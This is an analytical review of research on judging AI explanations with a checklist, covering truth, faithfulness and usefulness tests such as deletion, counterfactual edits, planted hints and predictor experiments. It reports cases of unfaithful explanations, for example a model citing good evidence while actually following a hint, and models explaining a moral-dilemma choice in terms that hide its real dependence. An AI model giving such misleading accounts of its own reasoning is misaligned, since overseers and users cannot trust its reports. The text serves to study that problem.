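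Researchers who train a model on a checklist need a measure that the training can't influence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to measure the judge's mistakes. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers to unfamiliar questions, and the researchers count the criteria that only the training judge marked as met. This count can't reveal criteria missing from the checklist, because both judges use the same one. To find those, researchers could ask readers who have never seen the checklist to compare pairs of explanations, one from before training and one from after, and choose the one they prefer.

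## Does a pass show that an explanation is true, faithful or useful?

Readers can prefer a false explanation, so even if a checklist always agreed with them, a pass would not show that an explanation is true. It also would not show that the explanation is faithful (it accurately reports what led the model to its answer) or useful to its readers. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, and each needs its own kind of test.

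### A wrong answer that passes

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can tell whether a model's answer is right. In one of the questions it used, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, the two carts have the same (A) velocity, (B) kinetic energy, (C) mass or (D) linear momentum. The answer is A. D is wrong because momentum is mass times velocity, so the heavier cart has three times as much momentum as the lighter one.

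Suppose a model chooses D and writes: "The right answer is D because the carts stick together and collisions conserve momentum." A rater who remembers only a little physics could answer Rubrik's questions like this:

| Criterion | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | It names option D |
| Reason | Yes | It says why |
| Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion | Yes | It is one correct, suitably formal sentence with a linking word |
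| Conciseness | Yes | There is no sentence to cut |
| Appropriateness | Yes | It is what people expect of a physics answer |
| Coherence | Yes | Sticking together and conserving momentum seem to belong together |
| Evidence | Yes | It cites a fact from the question and a law of physics |
| Plausibility | Yes | Both pieces of evidence are true |
| Emotional appeals, qualifiers | No | It has neither, so the rater stops |

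The verdict is "good justification", but the step from the evidence to the answer is wrong, because a collision conserves the total momentum of the two carts but doesn't divide it equally between them. If the first cart was moving at 4 metres per second, the total is 6 kilogram-metres per second before and after the collision. Afterwards the heavier cart has 4.5 of that and the lighter one has 1.5.

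A rater who knows this might judge that the explanation doesn't make sense as a whole and answer no on coherence. The verdict would then depend on knowledge of physics that the checklist doesn't require raters to have.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wouldn't count this as a malfunction, since they didn't design Rubrik to test whether explanations or answers are right. That choice makes sense because a checklist that failed every explanation of a wrong answer would give instructive and careless mistakes the same result. A physics teacher could tell from this explanation that its writer had confused the total momentum with each cart's share, but couldn't tell that from the letter D alone.

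However, the designers also suggest that Rubrik can identify where a simpler model is good enough and where a task needs human expertise. A pass alone can't support that decision, because it doesn't show how often a model is right. On essay grading, the models chose the right grade only 48% of the time, yet raters judged few explanations bad. Even if a fifth of the models' essay explanations had been bad, and all of those had defended wrong grades, about a third of the essay explanations would still have been good explanations of wrong grades.

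### What a factual criterion would require

The rubric could also ask "Is the explanation true?", but that combines three questions: whether the chosen answer is right, whether the facts cited are true, and whether those facts support the answer. The explanation of D cites true facts, but D is the wrong answer and the facts don't support it.

A model can also choose the right answer and give a false reason for it. When Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to sound sure and use few words, it correctly chose A but explained that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". This is false, since the moving cart loses a quarter of its speed. A rater with only the answer key would pass this explanation and fail the one about momentum, even though the facts in the momentum explanation are true.

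The rater needs different information for each of the three questions. An answer key shows whether the answer is right. To check the facts, the rater needs a source. For a reading question this is usually the passage, and for the carts it is a physics textbook. For an essay, there may be no source that shows whether the vocabulary is "relatively simple". To judge whether the facts support the answer, the rater has to understand the subject.

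The first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues helps show whether raters could manage without this information. In it, 122 people, most without expertise in the subjects, saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

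People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about likely mistakes that those probabilities contained. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a lay reader to spot.

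Sources help people check claims, though people can misread them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using a model's explanation, passages found by a search, or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. They were more confident with the passages alone than with the explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong.

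A model judge may answer physics questions more accurately than most human raters, but if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the explanation, it will confirm that mistake. A yes on a factual criterion, from a human or a model, is only as reliable as the source the rater checked, so the result should include that source. Raters also need a "cannot tell" option, or they will have to guess when they don't know the subject.

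### Why the text can't reveal faithfulness

A rater with enough knowledge can judge from the text whether an explanation is true, but judging whether it is faithful requires facts about the model that the text doesn't provide.

Suppose two models answer the question about Jack and write the same mozzarella explanation. The first chose A because of the mozzarella, and would have chosen another option if the passage had said that Jack hates it. The second chose A because A had been the right answer to every sample question, and would have chosen it whatever the passage said. The explanation is faithful only when the first model writes it. But the rater sees the same words in both cases, so a rater who applies the criteria consistently must give both the same verdict, however many questions about the text are added.

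Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that Rubrik doesn't explicitly assess the quality of the reasoning, but they think a good explanation generally indicates good reasoning. That may often be true of a student who has to work out an answer before explaining it, but it isn't true of the second model, which can write an excellent explanation of an answer it chose for a bad reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Readers can assess only its plausibility, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An obviously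 poor explanation gives the judge a reason to be careful, but a convincing false one may lead the judge to rely on a prediction whose real basis would be unacceptable.

The warning that Rubrik's designers discuss comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). The designers responded by applying plausibility only to the evidence, but this does not address faithfulness. The mozzarella is excellent evidence for A, and it is also what makes the second model's explanation misleading.

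### Experiments on the model

Telling the two models apart requires changing their input. The simplest experiment is to delete the evidence that the explanation cites. If the second model still picks A when the passage no longer mentions mozzarella, the mozzarella probably wasn't why it picked A before.

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on models that apply a rubric. The models read transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons and scored the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Language models also listed the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. The researchers removed these sentences one at a time and had the model rescore the transcript after each removal.

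For comparison, the researchers trained smaller models to do the same scoring. They then found the sentences that mattered most using SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Removing these sentences typically changed the scores more than removing the ones the language models had named. Removing the language models' choices from the smaller models' input also had little consistent effect.

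This is a reason to doubt that language models can reliably name what influences their scores. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two methods mostly explained different models, and removing any ten sentences from a long transcript may barely change a language model's score. The models also only listed sentences, so the study didn't test prose explanations.

Deletion tests can miss a real influence, too. If the passage also mentions that Jack had cheddar yesterday, a model that relied on the mozzarella may still pick A after the mozzarella is deleted, because the cheddar is enough to support A. Deletion tests therefore give better evidence that the deleted text mattered than that it didn't.

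The model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. For the question about Jack, a model might replace "mozzarella" with "toast". If it still picks A, it was wrong about what its answer depended on. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals.

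The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the reasons people gave. Since faithfulness and overlap both rose with model size, this may only mean that larger models are better at everything. A defender of checklists could still take it as a sign that explanations that seem good to people tend to be faithful, but it doesn't show that a reader can pick out the faithful explanations among those written by one model.

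*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests faithfulness by having the model edit its explanation instead of the question. The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question again with the new explanation as supporting text. If it now gives that different answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

This is weaker evidence, because a model that reads that Jack always has porridge will probably choose the porridge, even if it first chose A out of habit. The test shows that a model can act on an explanation, but not whether it did so the first time.

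### Planted hints

Researchers can also give the model a bad reason to choose an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. They ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a set of sample questions whose answer is always A. If the model switches to A only with the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that mentions only mozzarella is then unfaithful, even if its evidence is good.

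The hint test is one of the few that can catch a specific omission in a prose explanation, because the researchers know one of the real causes of the answer. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only when the hint changes a model's answer, which happens less and less often. If the hint changes two answers in a hundred, researchers have only two explanations to test. Resisting every hint also doesn't show that a model reports its reasons accurately on ordinary questions.

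### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that still works when models ignore hints. The test is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, then receives the description, the first model's answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The predictor guesses the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly identifies the first patient's age as decisive, the second guess should be more accurate.

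The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 33%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

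The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores between 11% and 36.5%. The predictors' raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

An explanation might help the predictor by mentioning sensible considerations, whether or not the model had used them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The table gives the average scores for the three strongest models in each family. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the benefit that the replacement explanations provided.

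| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Outsider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better than an outside model's in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small, since explanations from an outside model given only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

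That doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, since a stranger may guess the real reasons correctly. If a model calls a patient healthy because every test result is normal, any competent observer could guess that reason. The explanation matters most when the model's reason is unusual, and the averages don't show how often models report unusual reasons.

### An explanation that misled every predictor

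For most of the models that Mayne and colleagues examined closely, between 6% and 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the smallest models, up to 15% did.

In one example from a set of moral dilemmas, a car that can't stop will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

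The explanation states a choice, gives a recognisable moral reason for it and appeals to a fact from the question. It could easily pass Rubrik, and many readers would respect it. Its fault appears only when someone asks the second question.

Explanations were least informative on these dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes. Most of the results don't fit the idea that models hide socially awkward reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. The researchers think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

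Some of the unpredictability is randomness. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't score 100%, however faithful its explanations. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have scored 77.8%. The real predictors scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The study also found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness among the commercial models. The 12-point gain per doubling in the study of edited texts may therefore apply mainly to smaller models, or to the skill of editing a text.

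These results are averages over many explanations, so they can't show that any particular one is faithful. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for a model that does. But Jacovi and Goldberg asked for something close to these averages. They thought a strictly faithful explanation was a "unicorn", since any explanation simplifies what it explains, and wanted researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a given model and task.

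A checklist could include a question such as "Did the answer change when someone deleted the cited evidence?" But the rater would only be recording the result of an experiment, and the evidence about the explanation would come from that experiment. It would be more interesting to apply a checklist to the explanations that Mayne and colleagues collected. If those that passed helped the predictors more than those that failed, a pass would be at least weak evidence of faithfulness.

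### Useful for what?

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something, so its usefulness depends on who is reading and why. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses: dispute, debugging and advice. Someone disputing a decision needs to know what the model overlooked, a developer needs to know where it went wrong, and someone seeking advice needs to know whether to trust it. The mistaken explanation about momentum would help a developer or a teacher, but it would mislead a student learning physics.

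A faithful explanation can also be useless. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which one part of a model selects words from a text and another part makes a decision using only those words. The first part could make the decision itself and signal it through its selection, for example by selecting commas for a positive review and full stops for a negative one. The highlighted commas would be a faithful explanation, because they determined the result, but a reader would learn nothing from them.

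This may happen in practice. The researchers trained another program to guess such a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right up to 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, though the result doesn't prove that the system used it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible highlights and make better decisions, yet every highlight would be a false account of how the system reached its answer. So an experiment in which explanations help people is good evidence that they are useful, but not that they are faithful.

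### More confident, but barely more accurate

People, unlike the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study, may find an explanation persuasive without learning much from it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers, then asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

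With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The study is too small to show whether the gain in accuracy is real, but confidence clearly rose out of proportion to accuracy.

The volunteers' comments help explain why. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases, a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

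Model judges gained much more from the same kind of explanation. A stronger judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 30, averaged over several models' explanations. The judges' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. These differences are a reason for caution about Mayne and colleagues' results, because all five of their predictors were language models, which can sometimes use information in an explanation that most people can't.

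### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people also chose their own answers after seeing the model's answer and explanation. They mostly didn't use the explanation to notice and correct mistakes. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time, while the model was right 52% of the time. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of them.

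People without specialised knowledge scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research, so the model probably helped. But it seems to have helped by supplying answers, since its explanations didn't enable people to do better than someone who simply copied those answers.

The researchers then tested the effect of length with another 179 people. Some responses had long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and some had short ones of 24 to 34 words. Others gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words.

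People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Would a conciseness criterion help?

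This result seems to support Rubrik's conciseness question, which nearly all of the models' bad commentaries failed. If extra words mainly make readers more confident than they should be, readers are better off without them. A strict rater would also counteract people's tendency to give long explanations higher marks.

But shortening explanations can achieve only a little. In the same experiment, short explanations still made people more confident than no explanation did, and cutting an explanation doesn't show whether its answer is right. Removing the rambling parts can make an explanation of a wrong answer more convincing, as the one-sentence explanation about momentum suggests.

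Expressing uncertainty accurately did help people judge the models' answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some responses with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you which other answer to choose.

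Rubrik treats such phrases as qualifiers, and its test is whether they make the writer's attitude clear. "I am sure" and "I am not sure" are equally clear, so both can pass. A rater can't tell from the text whether the model had grounds for a hedge. Checking that requires the model's own probabilities, or a record of how often it is right when it says it is sure.

A conciseness criterion can also work against learners. A beginner may need a sentence that an expert finds unnecessary, and models aren't good at judging the difference. *ELI-Why* (2025) found in user studies that GPT-4 struggled to match its explanations to readers' educational level and often failed to inform them, especially advanced learners. On automatic measures, explanations by several families of models had much the same complexity whichever level they were meant for.

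A rater who tries to imagine the reader could easily make the same mistake, since an expert may have forgotten what beginners find difficult. Asking some beginners is safer, but they may call an explanation informative without having learned from it. To find out whether the explanation of the carts teaches anything, someone would have to take it away and ask students a new question, such as which cart has more kinetic energy. A student who has understood that the carts have the same velocity but different masses should be able to work out that the heavier cart has more.

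Researchers could test whether a pass on Rubrik predicts usefulness by randomly giving some readers explanations that passed and others explanations that failed, for the same questions and answers. If readers given the passing explanations learned more, or were better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, the checklist would be measuring something that matters to readers. The result might not carry over to other readers or purposes.

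### What a pass can support

The table lists six claims someone might want to make about an explanation that has passed. It assumes that raters apply the criteria consistently and that, where possible, the checklist has a question about the property each claim is about.

| Claim | Can a checklist support it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| It is well formed | Yes, alone | A description of the intended reader, for criteria such as word choice |
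| It has a reason | Yes, alone | Nothing, if the claim is only that a reason is there |
| It cites evidence | Yes, alone | The question or passage, to confirm that the evidence really comes from it |
| It is true | Only with outside information | An answer key, a source for the facts, and a rater who can judge whether they support the answer |
| It is faithful | No | Experiments on the model, such as deleting the evidence or predicting its answers to altered questions |
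| It is useful | No | Experiments on the intended readers, with a specific purpose such as learning or catching errors |
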